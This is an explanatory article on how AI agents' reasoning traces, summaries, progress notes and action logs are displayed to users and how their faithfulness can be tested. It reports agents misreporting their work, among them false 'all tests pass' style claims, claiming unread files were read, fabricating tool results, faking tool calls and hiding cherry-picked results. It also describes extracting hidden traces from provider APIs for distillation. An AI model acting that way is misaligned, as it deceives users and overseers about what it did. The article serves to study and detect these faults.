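Complaints can also influence which model a company releases. A product team choosing between two candidates might pick the one with tidier traces because customers disliked the last version. If the company does this every few months, its models may drift towards polished text even if nobody trains them on ratings. This pressure is probably much weaker than training that scores huge numbers of attempts, but a rule against training on ratings wouldn't prevent it.

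Users can't easily check whether a company follows such rules, whether the traces are shown or hidden. OpenAI has committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models, and outsiders have to trust it to keep that commitment. The commitment concerns training, where the damage occurs. The pressure argument is therefore a strong reason to separate traces from training but a weaker reason to hide them. Hiding them helps mainly if a company doubts that it can keep the two separate once customers start complaining.

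The Frontier Model Forum also allows for exceptions. Process supervision rewards a model for sound individual steps as well as for its final result, so it requires training on the reasoning. The Forum accepts that this could be the right approach even if the traces become less useful for monitoring.

Summaries can remove some of the pressure to change a model's reasoning to suit readers. If customers find the reasoning panel long-winded or odd in tone, the company can adjust the model that writes the summaries. At Anthropic, the reasoning model never receives the summary, so its reasoning stays the same. The drawback is that users then read a more polished text than the original reasoning.

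### The case for showing raw text

Users who can read the raw text don't depend on a second model to select the important parts. A developer can search it for a file name, and a user can check a surprising sentence in the summary against it. Outside researchers also benefit. Young, and Gema and colleagues, relied on open-weight models, where the raw text is available.

OpenAI publishes two content-classification models that provide their full chain of thought, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*.

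If making traces public leads to polished traces, the effect should appear in open-weight models. Young's results are mixed. All the models he tested have readable traces, but some acknowledged hints more than twice as often as others. Models with visible traces can therefore acknowledge hints at a high rate, but the study had no comparison group of models with hidden traces. A better test would compare how quickly traces become less informative over successive models from companies that show them and companies that don't, though this would require access to the hidden traces.

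### What a summariser leaves out

Many people would still rather read a summary. Some of the users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed complained that the traces came without one.

The model that writes the summary is usually a cheaper one that follows instructions about what to write. If it summarises while the reasoning model is still working, as at Anthropic, it may describe an approach that the reasoning model soon abandons.

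The instructions given to a summariser largely determine what it leaves out. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes several prompts for condensing traces into notes for a model to look up when solving other problems. Under one prompt, the model writes at most seven steps and is told to "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts." Under another, it records the failures, including why each mistake is tempting and how to avoid it. These prompts were not meant for user-facing summaries, but they show how much two accurate summaries of the same trace can differ.

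Failed attempts are often what a user most needs to know about. An agent might try to install a software package, fail, and copy an old version of its code into the project instead. A summary that reads "Added the date-handling code" would be true, but the user wouldn't know that they now have an outdated copy to maintain.

A summariser can easily drop expressions of doubt because they add words without adding a step. It can also hide a contradiction by keeping only the later of two claims. Park and colleagues found that people notice contradictions fairly often, so the summary would remove one of the few faults that readers are good at finding. In the LSAT study, summaries raised trust slightly without improving results, which makes these omissions more worrying.

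### Summaries compared with hidden reasoning

Few published studies measure how well commercial summaries match the reasoning behind them, since outsiders normally see only the summary. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared summaries with hidden reasoning they had recovered, using 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. All the traces were for problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The researchers can't guarantee that the recovered text is exact, but they kept only traces whose length was within 5 per cent of the length the provider reported. They used language models to find possible discrepancies and also read every pair themselves.

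In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, presumably because it remembered the problem. The summary kept this order in eight of these nine cases, which is reassuring because a summariser could easily have rearranged the text into a neat derivation.

In the ninth case, the model gives the answer in its trace and then writes "Let me verify by computing", which the summary changes to "Let me set up coordinates". Panfilov and colleagues point out that a reader could mistake a check of a remembered answer for the way the model found it. However, the printed summary still opens with "The answer is 293", so an attentive reader would have some reason for suspicion.

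In another Opus trace, the model tentatively recalls a value for the area of a region, with a question mark after it, then drops that value and correctly calculates the area as 507√3. The summary states as fact that the area is 225, then gives it as 507√3 a few sentences later. Presenting the abandoned guess as fact creates a contradiction, which might make a reader distrust the correct calculation.

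The GPT-5.6 Sol example is worse. In the trace, the model works through a counting problem, finds that 1,920 of 10,395 possible pairings qualify, simplifies the fraction, and ends with a short passage on how to present the answer. The summary covers only that last passage. It contains no mathematics, talks about being clear for the user, and ends with "Let's dive into this task!" A user would learn nothing about how the model solved the problem and might think it had barely started.

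Panfilov and colleagues suggest that such faults are to be expected when a weaker model summarises a stronger model's work. That may be right, but in the last case the summariser may also have received only part of the trace. The researchers chose these examples because they were striking, and they don't report how often summaries omit a doubt or an important step. The problems were also short and purely mathematical. An agent's trace can cover hours of work, so its summary has to leave out much more, and no comparable measurements seem to exist for agents.

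### One decision in three texts

Suppose the invoice agent at the first firm produces the following texts about its rounding rule.

| Text | Wording | What the employee might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "Rounding each line gives 99 cents, adding first gives $1.00. Per-line rounding is the usual convention. I haven't confirmed that this firm uses it. Going with per-line." | The rule is a reasonable guess that someone should check |
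| Reasoning summary | "Applied standard per-line rounding." | The rule is established practice |
| Progress note | "Found the cause, correcting it now." | The agent has diagnosed the problem |

The agent wrote the progress note before making the edit, so "found the cause" was only what it believed at the time. If the employee could compare the summary with the trace, she would notice that the summary leaves out the doubt, but she still wouldn't learn about the comment in the file, because it doesn't come up in any of the three texts.

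The comparison would also fail if training had already changed the trace. If the developer had trained the model on ratings from users who disliked hesitation, the agent might never write that it hadn't confirmed the rule, and the summary would then match the trace. The employee could still check the rule by comparing a few corrected invoices with the ledger.

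## Testing whether the reasoning text can be relied on

The invoice employee can check one rounding rule against her ledger. The team that builds the agent has to estimate how often the displayed text will mislead people across many tasks, which is harder. Published rates come from other models and prompts, so the team must run its own tests.

A team can plant a cue and check whether the trace mentions its influence, alter the trace and see whether the answer changes, or compare the agent's claims with the action log. Planting cues and checking logs work with almost any agent. Altering a trace requires feeding edited reasoning back into the model, which usually means using an open-weight model because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the raw text.

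### Planting a cue

A cue test for the invoice agent could go like this:

1. Collect tasks that leave the agent a choice between defensible options, such as rounding each line or adding the lines first.
2. Run each task with a neutral comment in one of the files the agent reads, and record its choice.
3. Replace that comment with one of similar length that recommends an option the agent did not choose, and run the task again.
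4. Keep the pairs in which the agent switched to the recommended option.
5. Count how many traces from those second runs credit the comment.

This adapts a method from *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), in which Chua and Evans put cues such as a professor's opinion into the prompt. For an agent, the cue belongs in a tool result, because Gema and colleagues found that traces mention influences from tools less often. Chua and Evans had another model judge each trace. To pass, a trace had to suggest that the model would have answered differently without the cue, and merely repeating the professor's opinion was not enough.

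Suppose the team runs 400 pairs, the agent switches to the recommended option in 100 of them, and the comment appears as the reason in 60 of those traces. The rate is 60 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 points, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly 50 to 70 per cent. The margin depends on the number of switches, not the number of pairs. With only 25 switches, it would be about 19 points either way.

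Some of those switches would have happened without the cue. Chua and Evans found that random variation and sensitivity to wording made their models change answers in about 1 to 5 per cent of cases. The team can measure this by running each task a second time with the neutral comment and counting how often the agent moves to the option the cue would have recommended. If it does so in 20 of 400 tasks, then about 20 of the 100 switches were probably due to chance, and the cue caused only about 80. In those 20 cases, a trace that doesn't mention the cue hasn't left out a reason for the switch.

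If none of those 20 traces credit the comment, the corrected rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent. If all of them do, it is 40 ÷ 80, or 50 per cent. The team can narrow this range with extra runs in which the planted comment recommends what the agent already chooses without it, counting how many traces credit the comment anyway. If 10 per cent do, perhaps 2 of the 20 chance cases did as well, and the corrected rate is 58 ÷ 80, or about 73 per cent. The margin of error grows to roughly 15 points because the number of chance switches is also an estimate.

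The extra runs also reveal an agent that credits everything it reads with influencing its answer. Such an agent would score 100 per cent in the main count, but its traces would not show users which comments mattered. Chua and Evans guarded against this by also calculating precision, which here is the proportion of traces crediting a cue where the cue had changed the answer.

A cue test can't detect influences that nobody planted, such as a habit from training or a sentence in another file. The agent may also treat a conspicuous cue differently from ordinary material, so the comment should look like one a programmer might have left.

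Zaman and Srivastava attribute many omissions to compression. Their figure of up to 90 per cent is the chance that at least one of several sampled traces mentions a professor's opinion. With 16 samples, one model came close to 90 per cent and the other two stayed below 50. Extra samples made little difference for cues hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. This is reasonable evidence that some omissions come from compression, but a user normally sees only one trace, so the team should score each trace on its own.

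The test should also count mentions in the text the product displays. If users see a summary, a mention that appears only in the hidden trace doesn't help them.

### Deciding what counts as a mention

The result also depends on who or what judges the traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 hint-influenced traces from his earlier test of 12 models. The table shows the share of traces each classifier counted as acknowledging the hint.

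| Classifier | All 12 models | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Phrase search, then a vote by three models on the rest | 82.6% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

Under the combined method, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models and OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth. With Sonnet as the judge, Qwen ranked seventh and OLMo third. A team choosing between the two for the completeness of their traces could therefore pick either one, depending on the judge it used.

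Much of the disagreement concerns traces that mention the professor's opinion and then present an independent analysis that agrees with him. The phrase search counts these as acknowledgments, but Sonnet usually does not. Of the 2,034 cases with the professor's opinion, 883 counted as acknowledgments under the combined method but not under Sonnet, and only 2 counted under Sonnet alone.

Young considers both readings defensible. For a display, the choice depends on what users need. A bare mention is enough if the employee only needs to know that a comment exists so that she can open the file. If the panel is meant to explain why the agent chose its rule, the stricter reading is right. In the professor cases, the model had changed its answer to match the hint, so its account of an independent analysis was probably misleading most of the time.

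Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range of their results. The 12.9-point gap between the highest and lowest overall rates is wider than the 10-point margin in the invoice example, and more runs would not shrink it. Adding a classifier should be affordable, since Sonnet judged all 10,276 traces for $48.99.

Two automatic judges can still share a mistake, and Young had no human labels to compare them with. A team should label a sample by hand. Zaman and Srivastava did this and found that their judge agreed with their labels 80 per cent of the time. If a judge mislabels 20 per cent of the positive cases and 20 per cent of the negative ones, it will report a true rate of 90 per cent as 74 per cent and a true rate of 10 per cent as 26 per cent, which makes good and bad agents look more alike than they are.

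Chua and Evans found that rewording the judge's instructions changed the absolute rates but affected all their models similarly. This is more encouraging than Young's reversed rankings. The results probably differ because Young compared different kinds of classifier, not just different wordings. A team that wants to track its agent over time should keep the judge and its instructions fixed.

### Altering the trace

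A cue test shows what the trace leaves out, but not whether the agent needed the text that is there. The usual test for that comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which changed a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed too.

For the invoice agent, the team could run the test at the moment the agent edits the rounding code:

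1. Save the tool results and the trace up to the edit.
2. Cut the trace after each sentence in turn, and make the agent choose a rule immediately.
3. Restore the trace, insert an error such as a wrong total, and let the agent continue.
4. Have another model paraphrase the trace without seeing the task, and let the agent continue from that.
5. Repeat each version several times, along with the unaltered trace, to measure how often the choice changes by chance.

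| Change to the trace | The choice stays the same | The choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The missing text was probably not needed | The agent probably used something in the missing text |
| Insert an error | The agent ignored the error or repaired it | The altered passage affected the choice |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording probably did not matter | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost something |

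Lanham and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and reasoning traces of about four sentences. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The same model can therefore depend on its reasoning text for one kind of task and hardly at all for another.

One of their inserted mistakes shows how an answer can depend on the reasoning text. In the question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2 per cent. The researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning. The model then calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 per cent.

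The researchers also replaced the whole trace with rows of dots to test whether extra computation before answering was enough to improve accuracy. Accuracy did not improve. Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every task, which is evidence that the choice of words did not hide useful information.

Longer traces can contain a lot of text that has no effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces from three open-weight models after every sentence. The answer usually settled abruptly, often because of a single sentence. In Gemma 4 it often settled after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. These figures leave out questions the models answered correctly without reasoning, so the unneeded share across all questions is probably larger.

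They then changed a fifth of the numbers in traces for hard mathematics problems. When the changes came before the answer had settled, gpt-oss-20b still gave its original answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they came afterwards. The comparison is slightly uneven because the model had to answer immediately after the earlier changes, with no chance to detect the errors.

The later text often contained hedging and rechecking. A user who watches an agent double-check its work may gain confidence from sentences that did not affect the result.

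### Why the result needs careful reading

If the agent makes the same edit after the team removes its paragraph about accounting conventions, it did not need that paragraph to choose the rule. The paragraph could still be true, because the agent may have weighed the convention internally and then written it down.

The result of inserting an error is harder to interpret, because an unchanged answer can mean that the model read the error and corrected it rather than ignored it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine open-weight models with wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and other changes, then let each model continue eight times from every altered trace. The models mostly reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait". The study used only problems that all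 the models could already solve, so recovery may be less common on harder ones. A team can check for correction by reading what the agent writes after the error, and by also running the version of the test in which it has to answer immediately.

Paraphrasing has a similar problem. Von Recum and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy and removed expressions of doubt, unlike in the 2023 experiment. A changed answer after a paraphrase is weak evidence of a hidden code, because the paraphrase may only have removed the expressions of doubt that prompt the model to check itself.

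A changed answer doesn't show that the trace is complete either. Suppose the team inserts "this firm adds the lines first" and the agent then adds the lines first. The agent clearly uses its trace, but the comment in the file may still have influenced its original choice, possibly through the text of the trace. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints could change what a model wrote, and that the changed text then affected the answer. Such a trace would pass a removal test even though it leaves out the hint.

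Ranking models' faithfulness by how much their answers change when their reasoning text is removed is unsafe. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a measure of this kind clearly separated two models but ranked them in the wrong order, because removing the text had less effect on the more faithful model.

As in debugging, comparing one altered run with one ordinary run is not enough. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts hints into the reasoning itself and samples 100 responses per question in each condition, though a team may not need that many.

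### Checking claims against the action log

Neither test shows whether the agent did the work it reports. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied an action it had taken. A team can look for such cases by comparing everything the agent tells the user with the action log:

1. Split the progress notes and the final report into separate claims.
2. Find the log entry that should support each claim.
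3. Check that the entry concerns the same file, version and conditions as the claim.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Read the log again for failures and discarded attempts that the agent left out.

Suppose the invoice agent's search listed four files that calculate tax.

| Claim in the final report | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I read every file that calculates tax" | Reads of three files | Contradicted |
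| "I changed the rounding rule" | An edit to one file | Supported |
| "All tests pass" | A test run after the edit, with no failures | Supported |
| "Totals now match the ledger" | No comparison with the ledger | Unsupported |

The last claim happens to be true at the first firm, but the agent had no evidence for it. With the same log, the claim would be false at the second firm.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports that coding agents gave developers in real conversations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 per cent), and three or more in 57. The conversations came from public projects whose developers had chosen to record them, so the rate inside companies could be different.

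In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. Genuine work often accompanied the false claim. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that a production service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an older version, and the new one had not started. The team therefore needs to check which version a result came from, as well as the result itself. In a similar case in *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development examples, although it had never run that version of the file.

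*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files and used tool records to see which files they had opened. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap.

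That makes about 55 per cent of all runs misleading. This is higher than the figure from real conversations partly because the researchers chose demanding tasks, after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They also counted cases where an agent failed to mention a gap, which a check of individual claims would not detect. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

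*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents stated a value it had never returned, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure clearly, and agents that were told about a failure reported it honestly. Clear error messages may therefore help more than instructions to be honest, which *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found reduced such behaviour only slightly. Some agents in that study fabricated local files, so the existence of a file doesn't prove that the agent obtained its contents in the way it claims.

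Software can do much of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. When simply asked to look for such claims, the same model found 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its flags were correct. A person should still review the flags. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), 2 of 15 provisional flags for overclaiming turned out to be wrong.

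A report can mislead even when every number in it matches the log. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes research agents that ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. Only the fifth step, reading the log for what the agent left out, would reveal this.

The comparison needs a trustworthy log, so it should use records that the harness writes and stores where the agent can't change them. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of agents that expected a grader to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

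### What a pass allows a team to claim

After the cue test in the example, the team could write: "In 400 rounding tasks, this version of the agent credited a planted code comment in about 73 per cent of the choices the comment changed, give or take 15 points, according to this judge." The team could not claim that the agent's reasoning is 73 per cent faithful, because the test covered only comments about rounding and not emails, search results or the agent's own earlier decisions.

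How often a model acknowledges a cue depends on the kind of cue, as it did in Young's tests. When Chua and Evans tested DeepSeek R1, it acknowledged the professor's opinion in 59 per cent of the answers that the opinion had changed. When the cue was an answer planted in the model's own earlier turn, the figure was only 6 per cent. A team should therefore test with cues that resemble those its agent encounters in use, and report the results for each kind separately.

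The tests have to be repeated when the model changes. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of eight tasks, a model with 175 billion parameters depended less on its written reasoning than one with 13 billion, so a more capable replacement may also depend less on its reasoning text. A new system prompt, tool or summariser can also change the text users see.

The team should hold back some of the cues during development. If it keeps adjusting its prompt until the agent mentions planted comments, the agent may start mentioning comments whether or not they affected its actions. Zaman and Srivastava warn of a similar effect if developers train models to name hints. Testing with the held-back cues, and including runs in which the comment makes no difference, would show whether the traces have become more informative or only mention more comments.

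## Choosing which steps to show to whom

The record of one invoice run can have several readers, and a product team should start with what each of them has to do. The developer who maintains the agent wants to find a fault. The employee may watch the run so that she can stop it, or come back later to decide whether to accept the fix. If the tax figures turn out to be wrong at the end of the year, an accountant will want to know what happened. A paragraph in the record about accounting conventions might help the developer find the fault but mislead the accountant about what happened.

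### Four readers and five kinds of material

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) proposes a workspace where people can inspect and edit a model's reasoning. It separates the records by what they can establish. A successful tool call is evidence about an action, a citation identifies a source, and a generated rationale describes an approach. The table applies this distinction to the four readers.

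| Material | Developer finding a fault | User supervising a live run | User judging a finished answer | Investigator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Yes, if available: it suggests where to look | On request: the agent writes faster than she can read | On request: it may help if she can follow the argument | Yes, if stored: it proves what the model wrote, not why it acted |
| Reasoning summary | Only without a trace: it may omit failed attempts | Yes, if short: it can reveal a bad plan in time | Not by default: it can raise trust without improving decisions | As a lead only |
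| Progress notes | Beside the log, to find claims that don't match it | Yes: they are quick to read | No: later steps may have made them untrue | Yes: they record what the user read at the time |
| Action log | Yes, with full inputs and results | The current action, and a warning before anything irreversible | Changed files, test results and sources | Yes, in full: it is the best record of events |
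| After-the-fact explanation | Rarely: a rerun is better evidence of the cause | No: there is no answer to explain yet | Yes, with arguments on both sides | Only if the user relied on it |

Experiments support only parts of this table, mainly the columns for the developer and for the user with a finished answer. The other two columns are based on what each record can establish and how much time the reader has.

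Someone supervising an agent as it runs needs to notice a bad plan early. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that reasoning text is often the first sign that an agent is going astray, and that seeing it can let people prevent a destructive action instead of cleaning up afterwards. That is plausible, but only if someone reads the text in time. When a run has hundreds of steps, a short summary of the current plan is more likely to be read in time than the full reasoning text.

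Investigators may find that the trace no longer exists in readable form. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) reports that the session logs Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer contained a 600-character encrypted signature instead of the reasoning he expected. He could still record the inputs, outputs and actions. A company that promises its customers an audit trail should check what its logs contain before it needs them.

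### Six ways of laying out the same reasoning

A team that decides to show reasoning still has to choose its form. Lim and colleagues compared six forms with 50 participants. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each of these forms:

- a direct answer
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- several step-by-step attempts, with a vote on the answer
- a plan, followed by its execution
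- a series of smaller questions, answered in order
- a general template from earlier problems, applied to the new one

The researchers kept only the 27 of the 140 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six forms. Each participant saw three problems, each in all six forms and in random order. For one problem, some of the traces contained a planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and participants had to pick the faulty step or say there was none. On the other two problems, they identified important steps and rated how far they would rely on the reasoning.

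| Form | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms on correct traces | Located the planted error | Would rely on it, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
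| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured reasoning but check plain reasoning better. Plain steps did score best on every measure except preference. But 13 people preferred plan-then-solve and 11 preferred plain steps, which is a small difference. The smaller questions were as popular as plain steps and almost as good for locating errors. What people like and what helps them therefore differ less than the conclusion suggests.

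With every layout, participants noticed that something was wrong in at least nine out of ten flawed traces, but how well they could locate the error depended on the layout. The layout may therefore matter more to a developer, who has to find the fault, than to a user who only has to reject a bad answer. Even when participants picked the right step, they named the type of error correctly in only 43 of 109 cases.

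The samples are small, and the location rates leave out trials where the participant didn't pick a step. If we count every flawed trace, people located 21 of 24 errors in plain steps and 12 of 24 in plan-then-solve traces. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is only suggestive because six forms allow 15 such comparisons. People raised false alarms on 2 of 26 correct traces with plain steps and 5 of 26 correct plan-then-solve traces, and chance could easily produce that difference (p is about 0.4).

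The location rates for these two forms also depend on only six planted errors each, because the researchers planted errors in factual problems only for the smaller questions and the template. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan-then-solve trace classified the error as the researchers had. Those errors may have been hard to classify, and a few such errors could account for much of the gap.

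Participants also saw the same problem six times, so they could catch an error by comparing a flawed trace with a correct one they had just read, which users of a product can rarely do. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and the participants were students from the principal investigator's courses. The direct answer isn't a true no-reasoning baseline, because it still had to include a step where the researchers could plant the error.

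The study also doesn't show whether plain steps help users reject wrong answers, because nobody had to accept or reject one. The reliance ratings came from problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly, so a form that raised reliance even on wrong answers would have looked just as good.

The results are a modest reason to show developers the steps of a short trace in their original order rather than rearranged under a plan. A long agent run probably needs headings and groups so that readers can find what they need.

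Picking out a few "key steps" for users is risky because participants hardly agreed on which step mattered most. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the form, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Highlights and graphs

Highlighting can direct readers to particular sentences, which helps only if they are the right ones. Conklin and North, reviewing earlier studies, report that highlighted reasoning can help people recognise correct answers but can also make incorrect ones persuasive. They also cite Graphionale, a study of reasoning drawn as graphs, where the effect on calibrated trust varied with the kind of task. These results don't support adding highlights or graphs to every display.

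In a study of code completion, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting the code programmers might need to edit helped them more than highlighting based on the probabilities the model had assigned to it. The invoice agent might assign a high probability to its rounding line. Highlighting based on the model's uncertainty would then leave that line unmarked, but highlighting code that a person may want to change could still mark it.

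Readers can also misread graphs. An arrow from "the usual convention is per-line" to "use per-line" shows a connection in the text but doesn't prove that the first thought caused the second. Conklin and North make this point about their own graphs, which link each stage of the reasoning to the sentences behind it. They also want each group of steps to include a count of what it hides, and to preserve contradictions instead of merging them into one fluent statement. Their trial comparing the workspace with ordinary chat and with raw reasoning is still under way, so it is too early to say whether any of this improves decisions.

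### Answers the user cannot check

An employee who doesn't read code can't judge the rounding edit directly, and she may be unable to judge the trace either. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and that people verify only when doing so takes little effort. A team could therefore ask what this employee can check in a minute or two.

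She could compare a few recalculated invoices with the ledger, or open a file that the agent relied on if the interface took her to the right line. She could also read the best argument against the edit, for example that some firms add the lines before rounding. That argument is useful if it is sound and leads her to look at the ledger, even if it isn't a faithful account of how the agent chose its rule.

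The evidence for preferring these materials to a trace is uneven. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people more cautious about wrong answers, but only general-knowledge ones. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against the answer worked better than the bare answer but not better than the full trace. The case for test results is mostly an inference from the facts that software produces them and that a non-programmer can understand a result such as "three invoices match the ledger". A team has good reason to try these materials first, but not to assume they will work better than a trace for its own users.

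Links and test results can also mislead. A link can make a claim look credible even when the source doesn't support it, especially if nobody opens the link. "All tests pass" would be less misleading on the employee's screen if the interface added that no test used an invoice with several lines.

### Private data in the reasoning

An agent's reasoning can repeat what it has read in emails, customer records and ledgers. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured this with invented user profiles of 26 fields, including age and health conditions. They asked models whether to share a particular field in situations such as booking a restaurant, and told them to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of private values. The eight reasoning models they checked still used private data in 19 to 78 per cent of their traces, with DeepSeek-R1 near the middle at 49 per cent.

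When the researchers made three models reason for six times as many tokens, the share of answers that kept private data private rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 points. The models apparently became more cautious in their answers by going over the data again in the trace. Users who see only the answer benefit from the longer reasoning, but anyone who reads the trace sees more private data than before.

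In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put eleven kinds of personal data, from names to credit card numbers, into the prompts of six models. On average, the data reappeared in 52.3 per cent of responses to an ordinary request and in 86.3 per cent when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning. The prompts asked for the data and a special template demanded the steps, so these rates are better evidence of how much a determined questioner can get than of how often data would leak in normal use. The researchers also tested filters based on fixed patterns, trained detectors and a language model, but none was best for every model and length of reasoning.

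Hiding the trace prevents only a small share of leaks of sensitive information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines agents that can combine information from several tools into a sensitive conclusion. Of 4,000 pairs of traces and answers, 440 leaked only in the trace, 402 only in the answer, and 2,855 in both. Hiding every trace would have prevented 440 of the 3,697 leaks, or about 12 per cent.

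Private data in a trace is a leak only if the reader isn't allowed to see it. The employee may already have access to everything in the ledger, while an outside developer repairing the agent may have no right to see customers' names. The action log can also expose private data, since it contains the tool results word for word, but software can apply a file's access rules to any log entry that shows the file's contents. Once a model has put a customer's name in a sentence about rounding, nothing links the name to the file, and a filter has to recognise it as a name. The safest simple rule is to show raw traces only to people who are allowed to read everything the agent can read.

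### Copying, and the limits it has led to

Providers have a commercial reason to withhold traces, besides the worry that readers' reactions will distort training. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, and competitors sometimes do this without permission. The Frontier Model Forum considers distillation from reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms. OpenAI described one such campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026. The operators manipulated conversations to obtain protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption.

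Full traces seem to make better training material than summaries. In Anthropic's own tests, which the reporter 许超 describes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. According to O'Shei, OpenAI saw the same pattern in coding and defensive security work.

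Both companies have therefore made traces harder to extract. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. O'Shei reports that the success rate of OpenAI's own test attacks fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

These defences also affect honest developers. A team that receives only summaries might tell the model to write its reasoning between two tags so that the product can display it. 许超's October report lists attempts to get reasoning written inside specified tags among the attacks that Anthropic now blocks. These refusals have their own category, "reasoning_extraction", and spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a set of third-party notes, warns that harmless work can trigger them. Anthropic's *Handle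 streaming refusals* tells developers who get this refusal to change the prompt instead of retrying on another model.

Anthropic says the rate of mistaken refusals is below 0.1 per cent, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests again. A product that asks for the model's reasoning in every prompt could have a much higher rate than that average. A classifier might not always distinguish a request to justify a finished edit from a request for the agent's reasoning text. The rules differ between providers and keep changing, so a team should read its provider's current terms before designing a reasoning panel around a prompt.

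The limits can also hinder debugging. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit the messages around a block of reasoning in the middle of a conversation, and on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the restriction covers every account. OpenAI's interface discards the reasoning that follows an edited message, according to O'Shei. The invoice developer would make this kind of edit if she deleted the comment from a recorded tool result and resumed the run. Anthropic says it still supports legitimate changes by other means, but she may find it simpler to delete the comment from the file itself and start the run again.

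Hiding a model's reasoning traces doesn't by itself stop others from copying the model, and it is unclear how much protection it gives. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that generate a detailed trace from a question, the target model's answer and, optionally, its reasoning summary. Student models trained on these synthetic traces did better on mathematics, science and coding than students trained on the answers and summaries alone.

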